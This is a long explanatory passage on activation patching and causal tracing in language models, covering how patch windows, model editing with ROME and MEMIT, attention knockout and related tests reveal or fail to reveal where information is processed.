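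Suppose ten MLPs each add one unit in the direction of "Seattle", and the model needs five units to give that answer. Restoring one MLP brings back only one unit, which is too little to restore the answer. An edit can make the same MLP add fifteen units in the direction of "Paris", which outweighs all ten original contributions. A successful edit therefore shows that the rest of the network can use what the layer adds, but not that the layer held the original fact.

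### Does the peak predict where an edit works?

In 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether edits work better at layers where tracing finds a larger effect for the same fact, using GPT-J and 652 facts that the model recalled correctly. For each fact, the researchers restored windows of five MLP outputs and took the largest effect over all tokens as a layer's tracing effect. They also used ROME to edit the fact at each of nine layers separately. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

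The correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The negative sign probably matters little, since the correlation was only −0.006 with the original unscaled measures.

The researchers then tried to predict success from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both. R² is the share of the variation in success that a prediction explains:

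| Edit | R² from layer | R² from tracing | R² from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one layer | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 0.677 | 0.024 | 0.678 |
| Fine-tuning five layers on a noisy subject | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

Once the layer was known, tracing added almost nothing to predictions of ROME's success. This is weak evidence against tracing, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But tracing was also a poor guide on rephrased prompts, where success varied more. There, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, and tracing added another 2.4 percentage points.

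The edits in the second and third rows of the table changed the same five layers that the window restored. This addresses another possible objection, that a window covers several layers while ROME changes only one. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads an edit over several layers. Fine-tuning adjusts weights by ordinary training, here with a limit on how much they can change. In the third row, the researchers also made the edit resemble tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the original answer anyway. This produced the largest contribution from tracing in their main comparison, at only 3.2 percentage points.

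They also analysed 74 facts with large tracing effects in only a few layers. For these facts, the choice of edit layer explained 92.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding tracing effects raised this to 92.9%. So the negative result isn't simply due to facts being spread so widely that an edit at any layer would reach part of them.

### What the window width does to the peak

The same study repeated its analysis with ten-layer windows and found nearly identical results. Window width therefore made little difference to whether tracing predicts editing success, though it did change where the tracing effect appeared strongest.

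Effects grew as the window widened, and the peaks for individual facts moved. In GPT-J, counting layers from 1, a ten-layer window plotted at layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, and points further left represent shorter windows. A fact whose important layers are near the beginning therefore tends to have its peak at layer 5. With narrower windows, such peaks moved towards layer 1, and peaks near layer 24 moved towards layer 28.

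*Does Localization Inform Editing?* attributes most of this movement to the shortened windows at the two ends. A peak at layer 5 can therefore depend as much on the chosen window width as on the model. Researchers could reduce the problem by leaving out the shortened windows or by reporting the layers in the best window instead of only its centre.

### How MEMIT's layers were chosen

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts at once by editing a range of layers. They chose the range from results for single residual states rather than from a window peak, although they also restored windows of ten MLP outputs in GPT-J.

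They used the experiment that holds MLP outputs at their corrupted values, this time on 501 facts. For each layer, they compared the effect of restoring the residual state with and without holding the MLPs. The difference was large in the early layers and shrank after layer 8, and they selected layers 3 to 8. (These are layers 4 to 9 in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which counts from 1.)

MEMIT first searches for a residual state z at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3 and changes each MLP to supply part of the difference between z and the current state:

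share added at layer l = (z − h(8)) / (8 − l + 1)

Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If nothing else changes, each of the six layers adds the same amount. In practice, each edit also affects the layers above it, so MEMIT recalculates the remaining difference after every step. The even division is part of the method, so it can't show how evenly the model had stored the original fact.

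Meng and colleagues tested their choice of layers by comparing five sets. Four were in the region with large causal effects, and the fifth was a set of late MLPs with small effects. Editing the late layers worked considerably worse, and editing more layers within the region with large effects worked better. They concluded that the causal analysis is important to MEMIT's performance.

The comparison supports editing early or middle layers rather than late ones, but it isn't a strong test of tracing. Edits to late layers might fail even if those layers had stored the facts, because attention may already have copied information from the subject to the end of the prompt. A stricter test would include edits to several ranges of layers that are outside the traced region but early enough to affect the answer.

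MEMIT has a clear advantage with many edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, its overall score was 85.8 out of 100, compared with 50.3 for ROME. This difference can't be attributed to the number of layers alone, because ROME applied its edits one after another and forced each key to produce its exact new value, while MEMIT calculated them together and allowed small errors. With only a few edits, ROME's changes carried over better to rephrased prompts.

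These results are compatible with the near-zero correlations in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Averages over many facts may lead researchers to a range of layers where edits usually work, but the tracing results for a single fact are almost no help in choosing which layer to edit for it. Many of the 652 facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside MEMIT's range, yet edits within the range worked.

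To explain this, the 2023 study suggests that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. An edit to another layer can then override what those layers contribute. Tracing measures where information that affects the answer is present during a run, while an edit's success depends on whether changing the weights can produce a state that later layers will turn into the new answer. Tracing may still help in choosing which token to edit at, since ROME works better on average at the end of the subject's name than at other tokens.

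### The same procedure on Gemma-2-2B

Researchers still use this approach to choose layers. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) repeated the tracing experiments on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They restored single residual states, windows of ten MLP outputs and windows of ten attention outputs. They also measured how much of the effect of restoring a single state disappeared when they kept either all the MLP outputs or all the attention outputs for that token at their corrupted values.

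The results of holding the MLPs and holding attention differed most in layers 3 to 10. Friedman and Song also applied MEMIT to eight candidate layer ranges, using the same 1,000 facts for each, and chose layers 3 to 10 for all their MEMIT edits.

A window peak alone could hardly have singled out this range, because a ten-layer window covers 38% of the model, compared with 21% of GPT-2 XL. Under the original placement, the window plotted at layer 6 covers layers 2 to 11, which is the whole editing range plus one layer on each side. A large effect for that window could come from important layers almost anywhere in the first half of the model.

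Testing candidate ranges directly is a better way to choose where to edit, because it measures how well the edits work. Using the same facts for each range prevents easier facts from favouring one of them. But the test compares average success and doesn't show where the model had stored any particular fact. Friedman and Song list the poor match between tracing and editing as a limitation that their method inherits.

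In their main experiment, they compared the model's active features before and after a successful edit. They identified these features with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that describes the MLPs' computations with a large set of features. When they edited the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, many of the features that disappeared had been active at the end of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25. New features appeared at the end of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, inside the range that MEMIT had changed, and also in late layers at the end of the prompt.

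Some of the new features were obviously related to Rome, such as one for Roman antiquity, but others had no clear connection to the fact. One feature in layer 7 ranked among the most changed in 12 of 25 edits, most of them about unrelated subjects. Friedman and Song suggest that it reflects the act of editing rather than the content of the new fact. Their comparison has a weakness, because they used a transcoder made for the unedited model, and it described the edited model less well on the changed facts. Still, a feature that appears in the edited layers for many unrelated facts is poor evidence that the model originally stored any of them there.

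## What have windows added where single-layer effects were weak or faded early?

In factual recall, researchers turned to windows because single layers had weak effects. In other studies, restoring a state works well in early layers but becomes less effective in later ones. This may be because the model has finished using the information at that position, or because the information still matters there but is spread over too many layers for a single-layer patch to restore it. Niu and colleagues patched windows to check for the second possibility in their study of how models read bar charts.

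### Reading a value off a bar chart

The study covers two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 28 language layers, and InternVL3.5-8B, with 36. Each question names a series and a category, such as "Geh" and "Lad", and asks for the exact value of the matching bar. The names are meaningless, so they give no hint about the answer. The model has to use the legend to identify the series, find the right bar above the category label, and compare its top with the scale.

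Niu and colleagues altered either the chart or the question so that the right answer changed. In the charts, they doubled or halved the numbers on the scale, moved the top of the bar by one tick, swapped two legend entries, or swapped two category labels. In the questions, they replaced the series name, the category name, or both. They then restored residual states from the original run at the tokens covering the relevant part of the chart or question. For the bar, they tried three regions (the whole bar, only the part that changed, and only the part that didn't), which makes nine conditions. Each condition had 500 questions that both models answered correctly before and after the change.

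When the researchers patched single layers, restoration faded earlier at the legend and the series name than at the bar or the scale. To compare how fast the effects faded, they divided each curve by its value at layer 0. Averaged over layers, the changed part of the bar kept more of its initial effect than the legend did, by about 17 percentage points in Qwen and 26 in InternVL. In Qwen, the scale's effect lasted longest and did not halve until layer 22, while the bar's effect had halved by layer 16 or 17. In InternVL, the effects of the bar and the scale halved at almost the same depth.

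### Higher restoration in the same order

Niu and colleagues repeated these tests with windows of two and four layers, because patching one layer at a time might underestimate how long information remains available if a computation is spread over neighbouring layers. If this explained why the effect at the legend faded early, wider windows should have kept that effect high for longer and brought its curve closer to the bar's.

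In this study, windows generally gave higher restoration than single layers but didn't change the conclusion, because the curves kept the same order and fell in roughly the same parts of the network. The researchers show the increase in graphs but don't report an average. They interpret it as accumulated recovery from replacing more states, and they caution that it doesn't show that every layer in the window performs the same operation.

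This is a weaker test for spread-out computation than it may seem, because a single residual patch already restores everything that earlier layers have written at that token. A window only adds control over what other tokens read from that token in the layers the window covers. If the other tokens have already received the relevant information from the legend, a window that starts after that point is too late, however wide it is.

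### Two conditions in which a window cannot recover more

In two of the nine conditions, the extra patches can't have recovered anything. Niu and colleagues don't make this point, but it follows from the update rule and the word order of their question. A window of residual patches has exactly the same effect as patching its first layer alone if every unpatched token before the last patched one has the same state in both runs. Later tokens don't matter because both language models use causal attention.

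The question asks for the value of the "Geh" bar at "Lad", with the series name first and the category name second. This gives three cases:

| Changed and patched | Differing tokens that the patch leaves out | Can a window recover more than its first layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Series name | None | No |
| Category name | None | No |
| Both names | The words between them | Yes |

When both names change, the words "bar at" keep their corrupted states, as "and" does in "When John and Mary". Those states can affect the category name.

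If only one name changes, the window curve can still look higher, partly because plotting windows at their centres shifts the curve. The window curve also leaves out the results for the last layers. Qwen's 25 windows of four layers start at layers 0 to 24, so the single-layer results for layers 25 to 27 have no counterpart. Restoration should be close to zero in these layers, because few layers remain in which other tokens could draw on the names. If it is exactly zero, the average over the window curve is 28/25 of the average over the single-layer curve, or 12% higher, even though no window has recovered more than its first layer. In InternVL, the increase would be 9%.

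These two curves must also keep their order, because both move by the same distance. The unchanged order is therefore informative only for comparisons that include at least one of the other seven conditions.

Windows can make a real difference in the image conditions. The image encoder processes the picture before the language model does and can spread the effect of a local change to tokens elsewhere in the image. When the researchers restored only the changed part of the bar, at the point where the image enters the language model, R was 0.94 in InternVL and 0.78 or 0.91 in Qwen, depending on how many surrounding tokens they included. R would have been 1 if no other token had differed, so some tokens stayed corrupted. The patched tokens could pick up wrong information from them in later layers, which a window would prevent. The researchers could find out how much of the rise has this cause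 by plotting each window at its first layer and seeing what gap remains.

### Where the effect of the legend goes

Patching windows at the legend can't show whether the model has passed the information to other tokens, so Niu and colleagues also patched single layers at other positions. After a legend swap, restoring the series name in the question had a substantial effect in the middle layers, where the effect of restoring the legend had become weak. The last token of the prompt became important in still later layers. Restoring the bars affected by the swap did little in any layer.

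This sequence fits a transfer from the legend to the series name, but two curves that rise and fall in turn don't prove it. The researchers therefore combined two patches in one run:

1. They ran the model on the chart with the swapped legend and restored the original states of the two legend entries at one layer.
2. At a deeper layer, they reset the series name in the question to its state from the unpatched run on the swapped chart.
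3. They measured how much of the restoration from the first step disappeared.

For comparison, they reset other tokens instead of the series name:

| Reset after restoring the legend | R in Qwen | R in InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.967 | 0.910 |
| Series name in the question | 0.541 | 0.701 |
| Category name in the question | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| Bars affected by the swap | 0.967 | 0.909 |
| Bars at another category | 0.967 | 0.910 |

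Resetting the series name removed 44% of the legend's effect in Qwen and 23% in InternVL, while the other resets did almost nothing. The researchers chose the two layers using 100 questions and measured the effects on 400 others from different charts, so the choice of layers can't have inflated the result.

A large part of the legend's effect therefore passes through the series name. The name might receive its colour from the legend, but the experiment doesn't show what information is passed. It does show that an effect that fades at one position can continue through another. A researcher who looked only at the legend might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using the legend's information in the middle layers.

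More than half of the restoration survived the reset in both models. Other tokens may draw on the legend directly, or they may have received the information from the series name before the reset. The series name could also draw on the correct legend again in later layers, because the reset covered only one layer and the legend entries kept their restored states. Single-layer patches at "Tower" have the same weakness, except that here the correct information returns after the researcher has removed it. Resetting a window of layers would prevent this, and could show whether the drop is smaller in InternVL because the model relies less on the series name or only because the name recovers more easily.

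### Cutting connections instead of replacing states

Researchers can also test such a route by blocking attention between two positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings, Filippova and Globerson did this over windows of layers and called the method attention knockout. They blocked the last token of a factual prompt from attending to chosen earlier tokens and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell.

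An attention head computes a score for each token that it can draw on, and the softmax turns these scores into weights:

output at token i = sum over j of α(i, j) × v(j)

Here v(j) is the information available from token j and α(i, j) is its weight. Setting the score for token j to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so nothing passes directly from token j to token i in that layer. The remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. Suppose the weights for "in" are 0.2 on "Eiffel", 0.5 on "Tower", 0.1 on "is" and 0.2 on itself. If a researcher blocks "Tower", the other three weights double to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

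Blocking a connection differs from replacing a state in several ways:

| | Replacing the state of "Tower" | Blocking attention from "in" to "Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens directly affected | "Tower" and every later token that attends to it | Only "in" |
| Information removed | What differs between the two prompts | Everything that would have passed directly from "Tower" to "in" |
| Second prompt | Needed | Not needed |
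| Main side effect | A mixture of states from two runs | More weight on the remaining tokens |

Windows are useful for blocking attention because each layer's block stops a separate transfer, so the blocks don't overwrite each other as residual patches at one token do. If "in" can get the same information from "Tower" in layers 12 and 16, blocking either layer alone may have no effect, but blocking layers 12 to 16 together stops both transfers. A larger effect for the window would then mean that more than one of its layers can transfer the information, though the information could still reach "in" through a third token.

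Geva and colleagues found that the last token receives information about the relation (such as "is located in") in earlier layers than information about the subject. This fits the hypothesis from causal tracing that the model first builds up information at the subject and later copies it to the end of the prompt. Khan and colleagues ran the same kind of test in Laya, blocking attention from the markers to the option names in four neighbouring layers.

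In the chart study, a comparable test would block attention from the series name to the legend over a window of layers. This would stop the name from recovering after a reset, but it would also remove all other information the name receives from the legend. The reset is more specific in this respect, because the two states of the name differ only because of the legend swap.

### Two layers and two tokens at once

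*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* provides a clearer case of a window making a weak pattern visible. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d". The model had to give the final value without writing intermediate results. It solved all new problems of up to five steps, the longest it had seen in training, as well as 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven.

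To find where the model keeps intermediate results, the researchers changed one number in the problem and patched the resulting residual states into the run on the original problem. This is ablation by patching, whereas the chart study used restoration. Single states had only marginal effects, so the researchers replaced blocks of two neighbouring layers and two neighbouring tokens. Across 100 problems, the effects were concentrated at the end of each step and moved into deeper layers from one step to the next, as expected if the model computes one result after another.

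The researchers suspected that the model computes each result along several routes, so that when one state is replaced, others still produce the same result. But their block added both a second layer and a second token, so its larger effect can't by itself show which one made the difference. It may well have been the token, because the extra layer can matter only through other tokens that attend to the patched one, as in any residual window, whereas patching the extra token removes a second possible copy of the result.

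The researchers compared several block sizes and found similar patterns, so the larger block mainly made the pattern easier to see. A second comparison gives a better reason to trust the pattern. They changed numbers in the first two steps, either altering the result of the second step or keeping it the same. For example, changing "a=4+6, d=a+5" to "a=4+1, d=a+10" leaves d at 15. The effect of the patches began to fade between the second and third steps when the result stayed the same, but remained strong when it changed. Both tests used blocks of the same size, so the difference can't come from a larger block inflating the effects.

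Another experiment restricted attention in every layer. Each step is six tokens long, and when each token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once tokens could attend far enough back to include the previous result. Even under the strictest limit, information could in principle have moved between steps through intermediate tokens over several layers, but the model had learned without any such limit. The result therefore shows that the model relies on fairly direct connections to the previous step. This supports the patching results and does not depend on the size of the blocks.

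Replacing one state at a time was enough to produce noticeable effects in a larger model that started from GPT-2's pretrained weights, so single-state effects aren't always weak on this type of problem. The researchers had trained this model on problems with the steps in shuffled order, and it seemed to combine the numbers directly instead of working through the steps. The two models differ in size, training and apparent method, and any of these could explain why only one of them required replacing larger blocks of states.

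### A null result that wider windows would not explain

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* reports a near-zero average recovery from single-layer patching in LLaMA-2 13B, which at first looks like another weak effect that windows might strengthen. The study used 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. It added either a right or a wrong one-token answer to each question and ran the model on both versions. It then patched the residual states of the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the logit of the right answer recovered. The average recovery was −0.01 in the middle layers and −0.05 in the late ones, with a standard deviation of nearly 1 in both cases.

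The paper leaves open whether this result means the processing is spread out. It recommends patching several consecutive layers, intervening on particular directions in the residual stream, and replacing states with those from other inputs. It also says that replacing the answer with a random token is needed to tell whether the model rejects a wrong answer or merely adapts to the text it has received.

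But if the experiment worked as described, R should be exactly 1 for every question and every layer, so the average should not have been near zero. The two versions differ only in their last token, so replacing that token's state removes every difference between the runs. This includes the input to the first layer, where the patch swaps one answer token for the other.

The paper takes the opposite view of early layers. It treats strong recovery from the first layer of StableLM-2 1.6B as a sign of an invalid patch, because the input to that layer can't yet contain the result of later computation. But later layers can recompute that result from the corrected token, so a working patch should give an average of exactly 1. The StableLM-2 averages are suspicious because they differ from 1, and the LLaMA-2 13B results are even further from it.

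The average may be near zero because the runs differed in more than one token. The sample answers in the appendix are whole sentences, although the method describes single tokens. If the answers were longer, replacing one state would leave other differences in place, and the tokens of the right and wrong answers might not line up. An error in the code could also explain the result. In either case, the near-zero average is poor evidence that the model spreads its processing over layers.

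If only the last token differs, patching any window of layers must also give an R of 1, so it wouldn't settle the question either. Any other value again points to an error. It would be more useful to check next that the patched run exactly reproduces the run with the right answer.

### The same number of neurons in one layer or many

Wider windows replace more states, so any larger effect could come from covering several layers or just from changing more of the network. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* by keeping the number of neurons the same and varying whether they could come from one layer or many.

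Their aim was to steer the model, which means changing its activations to produce a desired behaviour. They used 12 simple tasks, such as naming the capital of a country or picking the fruit from a list of words. Without instructions or examples, the models mostly failed. The method makes them carry out the task in four steps:

1. It compares each neuron's average activation on prompts with ten examples and on prompts with none.
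2. It uses gradients to estimate which neurons would raise the logit of the right answer most if their activation changed by this difference.
3. It adjusts the choice of neurons and the strength of each change in repeated rounds, taking the other changes into account.
4. It adds the resulting amounts to the chosen neurons while the model processes a prompt without examples.

The neurons are individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads at the last token. Changing 64 of them, spread over the whole network, raised average accuracy from between 1% and 28% to between 86% and 98% in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The 64 neurons are less than 0.1% of those available.

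Ernst and colleagues then restricted the method to neurons from one layer, a third of the way through the model. With few neurons, this worked much less well than choosing from all layers, but from 64 neurons upwards, one layer was enough for effective steering. Whether a behaviour requires changes in several layers can therefore depend on how many neurons are available in each layer.

When only a few neurons are changed, using several layers may work better because it includes more suitable layers, rather than because it spreads the changes. When the method was free to choose, it selected neurons mainly from the middle and later layers, but the single-layer test used an earlier one. A better single layer might have needed fewer neurons. Comparing the distributed version with the best single layer for each task would separate these explanations.

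Ernst and colleagues also found interactions between neurons in different layers. In a translation task, some of the neurons that the gradient estimate ranked highest lowered the logit of the right answer. Without the repeated adjustments, 64 neurons gave average accuracies of only 53% to 74%. The simpler version also applied the same scaling factor to all neurons, so this drop doesn't measure interactions alone.

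Like ROME, the method searches for a change that works instead of restoring a normal state, so its success doesn't show which layer or layers normally hold the information needed for the task.

### When the spread is over positions

Widening a patch over layers helps little if the missing information is at other tokens. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, give an example from in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They gave the model five examples of one of eight tasks, such as capitalizing or repeating a word, followed by a new input. They replaced residual states with averages from prompts for a different task and counted how often the model switched to that task.

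In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, replacing the state at the last token of the examples never caused a switch in any of the 28 layers. The same was true of the first token of the new input. Yet a probe could identify the task from the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy. Replacing several tokens at once, in layer 8 alone, gave very different results for the pair of tasks that worked best in this test:

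| Tokens replaced in layer 8 | Prompts on which the model switched |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the examples | 96% |
| Only the outputs in the examples | 94% |
| Only the inputs in the examples | 0% |
| Only the last example | 0% |

The number of output tokens replaced also mattered. Replacing one to three had no effect, replacing ten caused a switch in 10% of cases, and replacing all of them caused one in 90%. This resembles the earlier invented case of ten layers, where nothing happens until enough contributions are present, except that here the contributions come from different tokens. Cheng and Zhang didn't test a window over several layers at only the last example, but it's hard to see how it could work when the other four examples would still give the model the original task.

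The success was limited to certain tasks. Averaged over all 56 pairs of tasks, the model switched only 16.7% of the time, and 40 pairs stayed below 10%. The answer format had a strong influence. For example, writing a word in capitals didn't transfer to a version that also required a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples convey an output pattern more than an abstract description of the task.

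Their measure also makes the single-token results look more absolute than they are. It counts only complete switches to the other task, so a patch that made the other answer more likely without making it the top answer would still score 0%. Measuring logit differences could reveal small effects at individual tokens. Their conclusion that transfer works best about 30% of the way through the network needs some caution, because layer 8 was the earliest of the four layers they list for the multi-token test.

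### Different kinds of widening

A larger patch can cover more layers, more tokens or more neurons, and these studies differ in which of them the researchers varied:

| Study | What the researchers changed | How they widened it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Residual states | One layer to two and four | Higher restoration, same order |
| *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* | Residual states | One layer and token to two of each | A weak pattern became clear |
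| Ernst and colleagues | Neurons in attention outputs | One layer to many, with the number of neurons fixed | Much better with few neurons, little need from 64 |
| Cheng and Zhang | Residual states | One token to many, within one layer | From no switches to as many as 96% |

Only the last of these reversed the conclusion from the narrower patches, and it added no layers. Patching a different position was also the most informative step in the chart study, since patching windows at the legend did not show that the legend's effect had moved to the series name. When a residual patch has little effect, it therefore seems sensible to look at other tokens before adding more layers.

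This doesn't apply to component outputs, which contain only what a single layer adds. That may be why the best evidence for a gain from widening the patch across layers alone still comes from Zhang and Nanda's patching of MLP windows in factual recall.

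## What does a larger window effect show about the layers inside it, and which tests narrow it down?

Suppose a researcher restores the clean MLP outputs of layers 10 to 13 at "Tower" and gets an R of 0.62, more than restoring any one of the four layers gives. Together, the four clean outputs were enough to recover 62% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. This holds whatever the mechanism is, but only for these prompts, this token and this measure.

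The choice of corrupted prompt matters because patching can only trace information that differs between the two runs. In the names task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads when they changed only the second mention of the repeated name. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every version of their method found all three. A window that has no effect with one pair of prompts may therefore have a large effect with another.

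Some further conclusions are tempting, but a window effect doesn't support them by itself:

- **Every layer in the window contributes.** One layer may account for nearly all of the effect.
- **The layers do the same thing.** One might add information about Paris while another suppresses Rome, and R records only the combined result.
- **The computation happens in these layers.** A residual state includes everything that earlier layers added at that position, and an attention output may just copy a result from another token.
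- **The unpatched model relies on these layers.** Restoration shows that the clean states were enough, but other layers might do the same job without them.

### Other explanations for a large effect

Several explanations can be true at once, so the results in this table support an explanation without excluding the others.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| One strong layer | Patch each layer alone, then patch the window without it | One layer has a large effect alone, and omitting it costs about as much |
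| Complementary layers | Patch each layer alone while holding the rest of the window at its corrupted outputs | Single effects stay small |
| The window stops later layers from working against the patch | The same test | Single effects grow, and their sum approaches the window effect |
| The patch replaces more of the network | Patch equally many layers that are not neighbours, and insert states from an unrelated prompt | The effect is about as large |
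| The measure exaggerates joint effects | Compare probabilities with logit differences | The excess over the sum disappears in logit differences |
| The patch creates an unnatural mixture of states | Compare later activations with those in ordinary runs, and vary the context | Unusual activations carry the effect, or it changes with the context |

These tests are mainly for windows of component outputs. For residual states, the researcher should first compare the window with its first layer, its last layer and its best single layer, since patching one of these layers alone may give the same result.

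### Leaving out one layer at a time

A researcher can test how much a window depends on one layer by restoring all the other layers in the window and letting that layer compute its own output. The drop in R, compared with restoring the whole window, equals the layer's single effect plus all its interactions with the rest of the window.

Here are two invented cases, both with a window effect of 0.62:

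| | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One strong layer** | | | | | |
| R of this layer alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| R of the window without it | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.59 | |
| Drop | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| **Interdependent layers** | | | | | |
| R of this layer alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| R of the window without it | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
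| Drop | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

In the case with one strong layer, layer 12 adds 0.40 when the other three layers are corrupted and 0.42 when they are clean, so its effect hardly depends on them. The single effects add up to almost the whole window effect, so patching the window revealed little that the single-layer patches had missed. The other three layers also contribute, recovering 0.20 without layer 12.

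In the interdependent case, patching any one layer alone has little effect, but leaving any one out of the window removes about half of the combined effect. This supports the claim that the effect depends on all four layers, but it doesn't show that they compute something together, because the same numbers could arise if an unpatched layer counteracted the other three.

The drops in this case add up to twice the window effect, so they can't be shares of it. If two layers interact, omitting either one removes their interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

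The numbers also rule out an explanation based only on pairs of layers. Any three layers have single effects totalling 0.15 and an R of 0.30, so if layers interacted only in pairs, each of the three pairs would add 0.05 on average. The full window has six pairs, so its R would be 0.20 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.50. Its actual R is 0.62, so some of the interaction must involve three or four layers.

For a four-layer window, these tests take nine patched runs: four with a single layer patched, four with all but one layer patched, and one with the full window patched. Patching the six pairs as well would cover every combination. For a ten-layer window, the same tests take 21 runs, far fewer than testing every combination would.

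### When leaving out layers is misleading

Leaving either of two redundant layers out of the window may barely reduce the effect, even though patching each one alone has a large effect. The researcher therefore needs to test layers both by leaving them out and by patching them alone.

Sometimes both fail, as in the earlier example where restoring any six of ten layers recovers everything. The dependence there appears only in windows of intermediate size. Restoring four layers gives an R of 0, restoring five gives 0.5, and restoring six gives 1.

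Averaging over prompts can also hide strong layers. For example, each prompt might have just one important layer, with an effect of 0.62, and that layer might equally often be any of the four. Each layer's average single effect is then 0.155, and the average R without it is 0.465. The effect looks evenly shared, even though only one layer matters in each prompt. The single effects still add up to 0.62, which distinguishes this pattern from the interdependent one, but finding the strong layers requires looking at individual prompts.

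Leaving out a layer tests something else in a residual window. If a window over layers 10 to 13 skips layer 11, that layer still starts from the clean layer-10 state at the patched position, and the patch at layer 12 overwrites whatever it adds there. The result shows only how much corrupted information enters the position in layer 11 and reaches other tokens from there. When the patched position is the final prompt token and the answer is one token, omitting any layer except the window's last changes nothing.

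### An example with attention heads

Wu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 12 attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2. In the names task, these heads help determine which of the two opening names the model should repeat. Wu and colleagues looked for a single direction in the heads' outputs that represents the order of the names. They then replaced the value along it with the value from another prompt and counted how often the model's answer changed as predicted.

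No single head produced any such changes. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 caused the largest drops, but head 6 alone scored 0%, and the two together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model needs all the heads to carry all the information about the order of the names.

The heads in one layer work in parallel, so a larger effect from patching them together cannot come from one head responding to a patch in another, as it could with neighbouring layers. But the measure counts only complete changes of answer, which can make additive effects look interdependent. If three heads each lowered the logit difference by 40%, none would change the answer alone, but all three together would reverse it. Telling whether the heads depend on one another would require measuring logit differences.

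### Cooperation or a suppressed reaction?

Restoring a window of layers can have an equally large effect whether the layers complement each other or the window only keeps its later layers from working against the patch. To tell these apart, researchers can restore one layer at a time while holding the later layers in the window at their corrupted outputs. The earlier layers don't need to be held because they have already run. Meng and colleagues held MLPs at corrupted values in a similar way, but they restored residual states.

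In the earlier linear example, the second layer partly cancels the first, with m2 = x − 0.5 × m1 and output y = x + m1 + m2. For comparison, the table also includes the two complementary MLPs that add 0.5 each.

| Restored | Output, second layer works against the first | Output, complementary layers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| First layer, with the second held at its corrupted output | 1 | 0 |
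| Second layer alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both layers | 1.5 | 1 |

When the second layer's output is held fixed, the effects of the first network's layers add up to the joint effect (1 + 0.5 = 1.5). This always happens in a linear network, because every output that could carry one patch's effect into another is fixed. For the complementary layers, holding the second layer's output fixed makes no difference, and the interaction remains.

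A four-layer window needs only three extra runs for this test, since the last layer has no later layer to hold fixed. In a real model, the test may remove only part of the interaction. The part that disappears comes from reactions inside the window, and the rest comes from how the other components combine what they receive or from the measure.

### Smaller, separate and scattered windows

Comparing nested windows shows how much of a range is necessary. If layers 10 to 13 recover 0.62 and layers 11 and 12 recover 0.60, the two outer layers add almost nothing. Widening the window is also useful, because replacing more states doesn't always have a greater effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all the attention heads in GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating only the circuit.

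Comparing windows that share no layers shows whether one range has a much larger effect than the others. Suppose layers 6 to 9 recover 0.55, layers 10 to 13 recover 0.62 and layers 14 to 17 recover 0.58. Singling out the middle window as the highest would be misleading, since the others recover nearly as much. The three effects add up to 1.75, so they overlap heavily, as they would if each window could supply much of the same information.

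To test whether it matters that the layers are neighbours, the researcher can patch four scattered layers, such as 5, 9, 13 and 17. These should roughly match the window's layers in their single-layer effects and in how much their clean and corrupted outputs differ. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that one set contains stronger layers. If many scattered sets recover as much as the window, the gain comes from combining layers and depends little on whether they are adjacent.

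Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window of layers had a larger effect than the sum of the single-layer effects. This doesn't show that neighbouring layers combine better than distant ones, because their main experiment didn't leave layers out of the window or patch scattered layers.

### States from an unrelated prompt

A patch can raise R without supplying the right information. In the earlier example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. Suppose the patched states come from a prompt about a landmark in Cairo. If they remove the information about Rome and add none about Paris, the logit difference may rise to 0, which gives R = (0 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.5.

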